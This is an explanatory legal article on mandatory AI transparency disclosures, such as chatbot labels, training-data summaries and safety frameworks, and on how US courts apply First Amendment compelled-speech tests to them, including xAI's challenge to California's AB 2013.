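# Mandatory AI transparency disclosures and their constitutional and practical limits

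## What must be disclosed about AI, to whom, and why does free-speech law apply?

A mandatory AI transparency disclosure is a legal duty to publish information about an AI system or give that information to someone. The duty usually falls on the developer, the company that trains the system's underlying model, but it can also fall on a business that runs a chatbot or a person who makes a picture with AI. California, New York and the European Union have passed such laws. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives has introduced a federal bill on training data.

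In the United States, AI disclosure laws are subject to the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech. It protects companies as well as people, and it covers the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. An AI company therefore has a free-speech argument against a rule about what it must publish on its website, while a carmaker has no such argument against a rule about brakes. Even a lawful disclosure may change nothing if nobody reads it.

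### Four kinds of disclosure

The simplest disclosure is the AI-use label, a notice that content was made with AI or that the user is talking to a machine. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires the operator of a companion chatbot to tell users that it is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. *Article 50* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, is broader. It covers chatbots and deepfakes, and requires companies to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect what a viewer might miss. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

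A training-data summary describes the datasets used to train a model. California's AB 2013 (*Civil Code section 3111*) requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) to post a high-level one on their websites, whether or not they charge for the product.

Safety frameworks and test results concern severe risks from AI models. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and reducing those risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires the largest frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models) to publish a framework and to summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.

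*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models.

These duties require very different amounts of judgment from the company. It can state in one sentence the fact that a chatbot is not human. The sources of a dataset are also facts, but the company has to decide how much detail to give. A risk assessment takes more judgment. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but the developer still has to decide whether its model poses one. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts where they can, because courts have been more suspicious of laws that make a company characterize its own product as harmful.

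### Who receives the information

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's current text of the AI Act, requires different disclosures to three audiences. A company that provides a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including the model's testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give businesses that build the model into their own products a different set of documents, with enough detail for them to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using an official template.

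Disclosures to wider audiences are less detailed. Competitors and attackers can read anything published, so a legislature that wants trade secrets or security weaknesses disclosed will usually settle for a regulator-only filing, which goes to a public authority and stays unpublished. SB 53 partly follows this approach. Developers publish their frameworks on their websites, but they send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports go to the same office and are exempt from the state's public-records law.

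Business customers may have the most use for these disclosures. A firm building a medical assistant on someone else's model needs to know where that model fails, and it has engineers who can understand the information. In the EU, such a firm can also complain to the European Commission if the provider breaks its duties.

### How a disclosure is supposed to have an effect

Publishing a document has an effect only if someone behaves differently because of it, and lawmakers have had three groups of people in mind.

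One audience for these disclosures is users. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University that has filed a brief defending AB 2013, says transparency laws can close an information gap and let people make "more informed decisions". The judge in the AB 2013 case similarly reasoned that the summaries could help the public compare AI models on the market. For this to work, users must see the disclosure, understand it, care about its contents and have another product to switch to. A chatbot label is easier to use than a description of datasets because it appears during the conversation and requires no expertise.

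Disclosure may also improve the companies themselves, because they know they are being watched. A developer that must publish its safety plan may write a better one, or drop an embarrassing practice before a journalist or a rival finds it. This can happen even if hardly any ordinary users read the plan, as long as a few readers matter to the company. The California Legislature relied on something like this when it wrote in SB 53 that transparency can "advance accountability, competition, and public trust". A company could respond to scrutiny by improving only the wording of its plan, but SB 53 makes this harder by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and forbidding materially false statements about that compliance.

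The last group is regulators, researchers and other outsiders who can act on what they learn. Incident reports are useful almost entirely because of this group. The California Legislature wanted prompt reports so that the government could "monitor, assess, and respond" to emerging threats. The group also includes private people with a grievance. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot Grok on her drawings. A summary of the training data might give her a dataset and a collection period to check, though AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Outsiders can lack the capacity to use what is disclosed. An agency needs staff who can interpret the reports and some legal power to act on them, and a researcher needs enough detail to test a claim.

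The choice among these routes matters legally because a government defending a disclosure law must name the interest the law serves and show that the disclosure serves it. A state that says it wants to help shoppers must connect the required document to something shoppers do. On appeal in the AB 2013 case, California has claimed an important interest in transparency to the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

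### Why a duty to publish counts as compelled speech

Compelled speech is speech that the government forces a person or company to make. The best-known American case, *West Virginia Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), concerned a state requirement that schoolchildren salute the flag. Few people now dispute that the government may not make anyone profess a belief. But the law professor Alan Chen observes in *Compelled Speech and the Regulatory State* that the Supreme Court has extended the compelled-speech doctrine to truthful statements of fact, which has led to some of its most hotly contested free-speech cases.

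The extension is older than Barnette. Eugene Volokh, in *The Law of Compelled Speech*, traces the idea to 1894, when the Georgia Supreme Court struck down a law that required employers to give workers they dismissed a letter explaining why. The court held that freedom of speech comes with a "correlative liberty of silence". By Volokh's account, this disclosure duty on businesses was the first state statute that any court struck down on free-speech grounds.

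The modern reasoning comes from *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court rejected a rule that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what percentage of the money they raised had reached charities. As The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, recounts, the Court saw no constitutional difference between compelled speech and compelled silence when speech is fully protected. Making a speaker add something "necessarily alters the content of the speech". A fundraiser who must open with that percentage makes a different appeal, even if the figure is correct.

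The First Amendment applies to a law that requires an AI developer to post a training-data summary, because the law compels the developer to say something it would not otherwise say and dictates the subject. *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap* (Branum, 2025), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, accordingly treats every transparency mandate as a form of compelled speech.

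A law is not invalid just because it compels speech. Much ordinary regulation requires factual statements, from ingredient lists to the documents that companies file before selling shares, and a doctrine that struck down all of it would be impractical. Courts therefore apply tests of differing strictness, with more lenient ones for commercial speech, which includes advertising and product information. The Knight Institute, whose main work is defending free expression, wants governments to have "substantial leeway" to require accurate information about commercial products. Someone can care a good deal about the First Amendment and still think that listeners gain more from a disclosure law than the speaker loses.

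### Why lawmakers choose disclosure anyway

Despite this exposure, legislatures often mandate disclosure rather than regulate conduct directly by, for instance, requiring particular tests or limiting risk. One reason is that they don't yet know which safeguards to require. The California Legislature described the frontier as "rapidly evolving", and a rule that prescribes a specific safeguard may be out of date before it takes effect. SB 53 followed a state policy blueprint that, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, put gathering evidence and standardizing disclosures ahead of prescriptive controls. On this view, disclosure is a first step, and what it reveals may later justify firmer rules.

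The burden on developers matters too. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily when California acted, so for them a mandate mostly made an existing practice compulsory. The legislature complained that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail. It also conceded that publication would not be enough, writing in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

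Branum points out that courts tend to be lenient toward disclosures that support a broader set of rules about something other than speech. Her example is a company that uses AI to screen job applicants and must file evidence that it complies with civil-rights law. The filing is speech, but it supports a rule about hiring. A legislature that declines to regulate conduct, perhaps out of caution, gives up that argument and must defend its disclosure law without it. Branum adds that recent lawsuits have called some regulatory disclosures into question, so even the lenient treatment is less secure than it was.

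Free-speech law can also apply to rules that regulate AI directly instead of requiring disclosure. For example, Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the ban as a restriction on speech.

### How a disclosure law is tested in court

The challenger is usually someone the law binds, and the defendant is the official who would enforce it, often the state's attorney general. xAI itself challenged AB 2013, for example. Trade associations also sue on behalf of their members. NetChoice, which represents large internet companies, has done so repeatedly. In Montana, a political committee and its treasurer challenged a law on AI-altered images in election material.

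Most of these challengers sue before they are penalized, because breaking a law to test its validity can be expensive. The Minnesota ban, for example, carries fines of $500,000 per violation. But a court will hear an early case only if the threat of enforcement is real. The threat in Montana was plainly real, because three candidates had filed complaints about the committee's flyers and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices had written to say that he was investigating.

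A lawsuit can take years, so the challenger usually asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the law's enforcement while the case goes on. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to succeed on the merits (win its constitutional argument) and whether, without the order, it would suffer irreparable harm (harm that money cannot repair). The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

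"Likely to succeed" is a forecast, usually made before the parties have gathered much evidence. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 because xAI had not shown that it would probably win. He found it too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he also wrote that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI.

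A judge can also deny an injunction for reasons that have little to do with the Constitution. In September 2026 a judge refused to suspend the Minnesota ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to sue and the judge saw no irreparable harm, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on the litigation tracker AI Challenge Watch. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that the ban is constitutional. Courts have long treated even a brief loss of free-speech rights as irreparable harm, and *Judge* (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, attacked the ruling for making that protection depend on how fast the speaker sues. xAI appealed this decision too.

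Judges can also block only some of a law's requirements. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse-gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

A facial challenge targets a statute itself, while an as-applied challenge targets its use against a particular person or company. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* that the two differ mainly in how far the remedy reaches, so a challenger who wants relief for people outside the case must meet the standard for a facial challenge to that extent. The standard is demanding. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court required a challenger in a free-speech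 case to show that "a substantial number" of the law's applications are unconstitutional when judged against its plainly legitimate ones. The Court threw out two appeals-court judgments on Florida and Texas social-media laws because neither court had made that comparison properly.

Suppose a labeling law covers a hundred kinds of AI-made images and violates the First Amendment for three of them, including political satire. A facial challenge to the whole law would probably fail. A satirist could still win a challenge to the law as applied to her own work, but everyone else would have to keep labeling their images.

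In the Montana case, the committee had altered photographs of candidates, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. The court found that the law probably violated the First Amendment and granted a preliminary injunction on September 16, 2026, but only for the plaintiffs, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Montana can still enforce the law against anyone else while the case continues.

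## How do US courts decide whether a required disclosure is constitutional?

A judge hearing a challenge to a disclosure law must first choose one of three tests, and the choice often decides the case. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, the hardest test. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, most disclosure laws survive Zauderer review, the most lenient. The Supreme Court developed these tests in cases about flags, electricity advertising and lawyers, and lower courts still disagree about when Zauderer review applies.

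### From slogans to facts

The Supreme Court first applied the rule against compelled speech to statements of belief. In *Barnette*, the flag-salute case, it held that no official may prescribe "what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or other matters of opinion. *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) applied the rule to a license plate. New Hampshire had prosecuted George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness, for taping over the state motto, "Live Free or Die". The Court ruled that the state could not make him display its message on his car. According to Chen, these are the only two Supreme Court cases in which a law made individuals say or display a purely ideological statement. He thinks much of the doctrine's difficulty comes from courts borrowing from them in cases that don't involve such statements.

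In *Riley*, the fundraising case, North Carolina argued that the percentage fundraisers had to disclose was commercial information and deserved less protection. The Court answered that the commercial part of a charity appeal is "inextricably intertwined" with the persuasive part, so the whole appeal gets full protection. But it said the state could still make fundraisers reveal that they were paid professionals, and could publish their financial reports itself.

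### The three tests

By default, courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Preventing deaths is a compelling interest, so the government usually has more trouble showing narrow tailoring, because it can often publish the information itself without burdening anyone's speech.

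The intermediate test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). To save energy, New York had banned utilities from running ads that promoted electricity use. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it also covered ads for devices that would not have raised total consumption. Under the test, speech is protected only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading, since the government may ban misleading advertising outright. To restrict protected speech, the government must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Courts have since relaxed the last requirement to a "reasonable fit", so the government must justify the option it chose but need not choose the least burdensome one.

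Zauderer review takes its name from Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they could still owe litigation costs, such as filing fees. Ohio reprimanded him for the omission. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld the requirement that lawyers disclose these costs. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly for its value to customers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding accurate facts about his own terms.

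In *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* (2026), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, broke the test into four elements. The information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and it must concern the terms on which the speaker offers a service. The requirement must be reasonably related to the state's interest and must not be "unjustified or unduly burdensome".

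The Supreme Court used the test again in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010). Congress had required law firms that advertised help with debts to say that they were debt relief agencies and helped people file for bankruptcy. One firm objected that the government had not shown that the firm's advertisements were misleading. The Court held that no such proof was necessary, because an advertisement that promises debt relief without mentioning bankruptcy is inherently misleading. The ruling reduced the evidence governments needed but kept the test tied to misleading advertising. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but doubted that forcing a disclosure harms speech less than suppressing speech does.

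Thomas later wrote the majority opinion in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (NIFLA, 2018), which made the test harder to satisfy. The case concerned two notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, which oppose abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply Zauderer review to this notice because it described the state's services instead of the clinics' own and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Unlicensed centers had to say that they had no medical license. The Court found that this notice would fail even Zauderer review because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and because a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed to add a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

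The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Chen criticizes the majority for never explaining why its ruling did not apply to them.

### Is the speech commercial?

A judge usually starts by asking whether the disclosure is commercial speech, because a public disclosure that is not commercial speech is subject to strict scrutiny. The clearest examples of commercial speech propose a transaction, as an advertisement does. Branum gives a wider definition that courts also use: speech that relates solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience. A report on a company's website might or might not qualify as commercial speech.

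The Ninth Circuit drew this line in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, its November 2026 ruling on California's climate-reporting laws. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated a company's report of its own emissions as commercial speech because such figures "function like product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal lower returns. The court found emissions by a company's suppliers and customers too remote from its own operations and its dealings with investors, so it applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report them. It also applied strict scrutiny to required reports on climate-related financial risk, as it had in 2024 to social-media companies' reports on how they moderate hate speech.

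In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon reporting law and treated drug companies' explanations of their price increases as commercial speech. That is a little surprising, because Oregon requires a narrative of all the major factors behind an increase, much as California required one about climate risk. The difference may be that a drug company explains a decision it has already made about its own prices. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes the climate-risk reports as requiring predictions about future legislation, lawsuits and damage to reputation.

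### Is it a fact about the company's own product?

The DoorDash case shows that a requirement to disclose accurate information may not qualify for Zauderer review. New York City had required delivery apps to give restaurants, on request, the name, phone number, email address, delivery address and order of every customer who had bought from them. The Second Circuit refused to apply Zauderer because these facts described the customers, not the apps' service. It contrasted this data with calorie counts on menus and mercury labels on lamps, which it had upheld in earlier cases. It suggested that information about the apps might include the commissions they charge or how they rank restaurants.

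The city also lost under the Central Hudson test. Its law presumed that customers consented and made those who didn't opt out again with every order. The city had an obvious alternative in an opt-in system, which Uber Eats already used under some agreements, and it had no evidence that this would serve restaurants worse. A law that made an AI developer hand over details about its users, or about the people whose writing it collected, would face the same objections.

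A factually true label can also mislead. A Texas law requires some foods to carry warning labels that purport to give the views of regulators in four foreign jurisdictions. A federal court suspended the requirement, and Texas's appeal was pending in August 2026. In a brief in *American Beverage Association v. Paxton* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the labels are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

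### Is it uncontroversial?

Courts have used "controversial" in two senses, and not consistently. A statement can be controversial because people dispute whether it is true, or because it draws the speaker into a political or moral dispute even if it is true.

In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a rule requiring phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. People disagreed about whether the radiation was dangerous, but the notice described the guidelines correctly. The court noted that the rule did not make shops "take sides in a heated political controversy".

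Later panels of the same court required stronger scientific support for warnings. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer, including acrylamide, which forms when people fry or bake starchy food. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped new lawsuits over missing acrylamide warnings on food, because scientists had not settled whether eating the chemical gives people cancer.

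The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified the next chemical, the weedkiller glyphosate, as probably carcinogenic, while the US Environmental Protection Agency considered it unlikely to cause cancer. California proposed a warning that reported both positions. In *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* (2023), a case brought by wheat growers and others, the Ninth Circuit majority rejected even this version because it would still convey to customers the disputed message that glyphosate is unsafe. The majority then applied the Central Hudson test and struck down the requirement, since California could have advertised its opinion itself. The result is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley case, because both notices reported what official bodies had concluded and hinted at a danger that scientists disputed.

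The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, was more favorable to the government in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2024). The Food and Drug Administration wanted to require eleven new cigarette warnings with realistic pictures, including one of a woman with a large tumor on her neck. Tobacco companies argued that the pictures were meant to provoke emotion and so were not purely factual. The court held that an image can be upsetting and still accurate, and that the harms of smoking were well enough established. The Washington Legal Foundation (2024), a group that litigates for free enterprise, urged the Supreme Court to decide whether "provocative and misleading" warnings could count as factual, but the Court declined to hear the case.

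*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015) concerned a morally controversial disclosure. Congress had ordered companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules required companies that could not rule this out to report that their products had not been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, struck down that requirement, partly because the phrase made companies confess moral responsibility for a war. The court left in place the duties to investigate and file a report.

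Chen would drop the word "uncontroversial" because he thinks a true fact cannot be controversial in itself and that, in a polarized country, someone will dispute almost anything. He would normally uphold a required disclosure that is objectively true, reasonable in content and scope, and useful to a legitimate state interest. The cigarette decision suggests that courts can ignore disputes manufactured for a lawsuit. The glyphosate decision supports his concern better, because the state lost even though it had tried to describe the dispute fairly.

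### Is it unduly burdensome?

A disclosure requirement can be unconstitutional because it burdens the speaker too much, even if the disclosure is accurate and undisputed. In 2019, an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to fill a fifth of every advertisement for sugary drinks, because the evidence suggested that a warning half the size would work. The Fifth Circuit, by contrast, let the government require warnings on the top half of the front and back of each cigarette pack, which left the companies the other half for their brands.

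A disclosure requirement that is too burdensome to pass the lenient Zauderer test will usually be struck down, because it is unlikely to pass the stricter Central Hudson test either. If a disclosure instead falls outside Zauderer review because it is controversial, the government can still try to defend it under Central Hudson. For an AI developer, the burden is more likely to be extra work and lost trade secrets than lost advertising space. Branum advises lawmakers to consider company size, since a reporting duty that a large firm can easily handle could keep a small one out of the market.

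### What is Zauderer review for?

Judges also disagree about whether the lenient test covers ordinary factual disclosures. The broadest reading applies it to such disclosures whatever legitimate purpose the government has. The full D.C. Circuit adopted this reading in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), upholding mandatory labels showing where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The court relied on shoppers' long-standing interest in where products come from and on the labels' usefulness in a food poisoning outbreak. The decisions on calorie counts, mercury lamps, phones and cigarettes rest on the same reading. It has a sensible rationale, because customers benefit from accurate information whether or not the seller has misled them.

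Other courts treat Zauderer as an exception within Central Hudson, the ordinary test for commercial speech. If a disclosure doesn't fit the exception, they apply the ordinary test, as the Ninth Circuit did with glyphosate warnings. A court can also skip the question of whether the exception applies if the law passes Central Hudson, because it would then pass Zauderer's easier test too. The Ninth Circuit did this with Oregon's drug-price reports and again in 2026 with companies' reports of their own emissions, so neither decision settled how far the exception reaches.

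Under the narrowest reading, the test applies only to disclosures that correct deception. Supporters of this reading can quote the 1985 opinion, as the Cato Institute (2024) did in the cigarette case. In that opinion, the Court wrote that an advertiser has enough protection if the disclosure is "reasonably related to the State's interest in preventing deception of consumers". Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who dissented in the meat case, argued that a state may demand a correction only because it could have banned the deceptive advertisement entirely. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) endorses that argument. Sokhansanj and Arnold call the narrow reading a minority position, though they note that the Supreme Court has never applied the test in any other setting. If this reading prevailed, governments could still defend calorie-count requirements, but only under the Central Hudson test.

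Courts also disagree about which kinds of documents Zauderer review covers. The majority in the conflict-minerals case limited it to advertising and labels at the point of sale, which would exclude reports to regulators and most documents on a company's website. But in 2023 the Fifth Circuit applied it to an SEC rule that required companies to explain to investors why they were buying back their own shares. It is therefore unclear whether Zauderer review applies to the many AI transparency laws that require disclosures on web pages.

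Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge and now a Supreme Court justice, voted to uphold the meat labels for a different reason. He used history and tradition to decide which government interests were substantial enough, and found that governments had long required disclosures to prevent deception or protect health and safety. Judge Park applied this approach in a separate opinion in the DoorDash case and concluded that helping restaurants compete was not a substantial interest. A state defending an AI law before such judges would do better to argue that the law protects safety or prevents deception than that it helps one industry against another.

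The Supreme Court may soon take up part of the dispute, as the drug industry has asked it to review the Oregon decision in *PhRMA v. O'Day*. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026), the free-speech question is whether a reporting rule gets intermediate scrutiny, and passes it, so long as it aims to correct product-specific "information asymmetries". Oregon replied in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit had applied settled law and that the appeals courts do not disagree. In June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's views. It goes on to hear roughly 70 to 75% of cases in which it does so, according to Morgan's *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* (2026). xAI has filed a brief supporting the drug companies, arguing, in Morgan's summary, that Oregon's logic would let a government extract any information it thinks consumers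 might find interesting. A ruling could still leave Zauderer's scope open, because the Ninth Circuit did not rely on that case when it upheld the law.

In April 2026, the Supreme Court decided a compelled-disclosure case about donors rather than products. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the Court held that a religious nonprofit could sue over a New Jersey subpoena for its donors' personal information because the demand already injured its freedom of association. Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* reports that the Court recalled that such demands can deter people even when only the government would see the names. The ruling does not change the tests for product disclosures, but it suggests that keeping a filing confidential will not always remove the First Amendment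 problem.

### Three statements about AI

Suppose a state requires a company that sells access to a chatbot to display one of three sentences.

"You are talking to an AI" is the easiest disclosure to defend. It describes the company's own service, nobody disputes it, and it takes up one line. Branum uses a similar notice on a subscription chatbot as an example of a disclosure that should get Zauderer review. The notice may even satisfy judges who limit that test to preventing deception, if users could otherwise mistake the chatbot for a person. *Riley* also supports it, because the Court accepted that a state could require paid fundraisers to reveal their status. The analysis changes if the state requires a label on a novel or a political cartoon, because that speech isn't commercial.

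"This model was trained on copyrighted works" is also a fact about a product. US copyright covers most new writing and pictures as soon as someone creates them, so the sentence is true of nearly every large language model. A developer could still call it controversial, because companies and artists are fighting in court over whether such training is legal, and could compare it to the conflict-minerals label. The comparison is weak because the sentence, unlike "trained on stolen works", does not accuse the developer of anything. The burden depends on how much detail the state requires. One sentence is easy to provide, but a list of every work could be enormous and reveal trade secrets. The bigger risk for the state is that a judge will reserve Zauderer review for misleading advertising. The judge in the AB 2013 case applied the Central Hudson test for roughly that reason. Under that test,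 the state would have to show that it had asked for no more than it needed.

A law requiring developers to say "This model could cause a catastrophe" would probably fail, because the statement is a prediction that experts dispute and it makes the company condemn its own product. Branum doubts that a required notice about AI's "existential risks to humanity" would count as factual or uncontroversial. In *The Right Not to Speak*, Calvert (2026) makes a parallel objection to the warnings that California requires on social media, which he regards as subjective government opinions about supposed dangers. After the glyphosate decision, adding that other experts disagree might not make the requirement constitutional, and after the climate-risk decision a court might not treat the statement as commercial speech at all. The state has a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it could publish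 the warning on its own website instead. It would have a better chance if it required the developer to report a result, such as how often the model gave dangerous instructions in a specified test.

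## Can a state make AI companies describe their training data?

California's AB 2013 already requires AI companies to describe their training data, and the courts have so far allowed it. In *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, xAI argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without payment and is too vague to follow.

### What AB 2013 requires

The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It binds anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use in California, or who changes one substantially, for instance by retraining it so that it performs differently. It reaches back to systems released since January 1, 2022. According to Popular AI, it has no exemption for small companies or for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve topics:

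1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. how many data points they contain, in general ranges if the developer prefers, with estimates for datasets that keep changing
4. what types of data points they contain
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
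7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data (data generated by a computer)

These topics are a minimum, since the required summary is "not limited to" them. The law exempts three kinds of system: those used only for security and integrity, those used only to operate aircraft, and those built for national security or defense and available only to federal bodies.

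AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, and Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to do so. The attorney general had issued no guidance as of January 2026, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), so developers had to decide for themselves how much detail a high-level summary needs.

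xAI posted its summary on December 30, 2025. It names broad groups of data, including public internet data and material from third parties. OpenAI's summary is similar, with groups such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Anthropic posted one too, and neither company sued. xAI described its own summary to the court as a "high-level, limited disclosure" that revealed no trade secrets. If a summary this general satisfies the law, xAI has little to complain about. Its case rests on the fear that California will demand more.

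### The lawsuit

xAI sued the day before it posted the summary, in the federal district court for the Central District of California. The defendant is Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general. In a January filing, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked Judge Jesus Bernal to suspend enforcement on three grounds. One was the First Amendment. Another was the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. The third was the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which courts read as forbidding laws too vague to follow.

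California first argued that xAI lacked standing to sue because it had no real or threatened injury. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge disagreed because xAI had complied only in part and clearly did not want to disclose more, and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. A developer can therefore post a thin summary and still challenge the duty to post a fuller one. But on March 4, 2026, the judge found that xAI was unlikely to succeed on any of its three claims.

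### Why the judge treated the summary as commercial speech

xAI wanted strict scrutiny. It compared AB 2013 to the fundraising rule in *Riley*, because both laws made a speaker convey facts that it would rather keep to itself. It also accused California of favoring some viewpoints over others. xAI pointed to the exemptions, which cover military and aviation models but not, for example, models for creative writing, and to a legislative analysis that presented transparency as a way to find biased data. Sokhansanj considers the argument about exemptions weak, since sparing a system because of its purpose does not obviously discriminate against anyone's opinion.

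Judge Bernal started closer to xAI's position than the result suggests. He reasoned that, under the Ninth Circuit's decision on Oregon's drug-price law, a law that makes a company speak directly to the public generally gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. California's chances therefore depended heavily on whether a training-data summary counts as commercial speech.

The summary that AB 2013 requires differs from the usual examples of commercial speech because it is not an advertisement and xAI does not want to publish it. The judge relied on Ninth Circuit decisions that had extended the category to required disclosures about "actual or potential" transactions. He reasoned that AB 2013 fits because it gives people information that helps them choose between xAI's model and its rivals. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate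 First Amendment* reprints long extracts from the ruling. In one, the judge gives the example of someone who wants to know whether a developer used certain medical data in order to decide how far to rely on the model, and he sees nothing political in that.

He also found no sign that California was trying to control what models say. xAI had quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but he traced it to the California Labor Federation, a union group that supported the bill. No legislator had said it, and it was not in the law. He accepted that some people might pick a model for the perceived politics of its training data, and thought they were entitled to.

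This reasoning could apply to many other disclosures, since almost any fact about a company might affect someone's decision to buy from it. The judge did not need to say which facts would be too remote.

### Why he applied the Central Hudson test

Judge Bernal decided that the speech was probably commercial, and then had to choose between the two more lenient tests. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find that the summaries met the requirements for Zauderer review. But the Supreme Court had made only limited use of that test outside misleading advertising, and a law about AI datasets seemed to him even further from the test's origins. So he applied the Central Hudson test.

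xAI argued that the summaries would not help consumers at all. Customers care how well a model performs, xAI wrote, and can learn that from test results, which it already publishes in documents called model cards. Only competitors have the expertise to use facts about datasets. The judge replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of them. That answers the extreme version of the argument. It doesn't answer a milder one, that very few consumers will use them, and he acknowledged that evidence might later show the summaries to be of limited use for important decisions. He also noted that satisfying "consumer curiosity" is generally not a substantial enough interest by itself.

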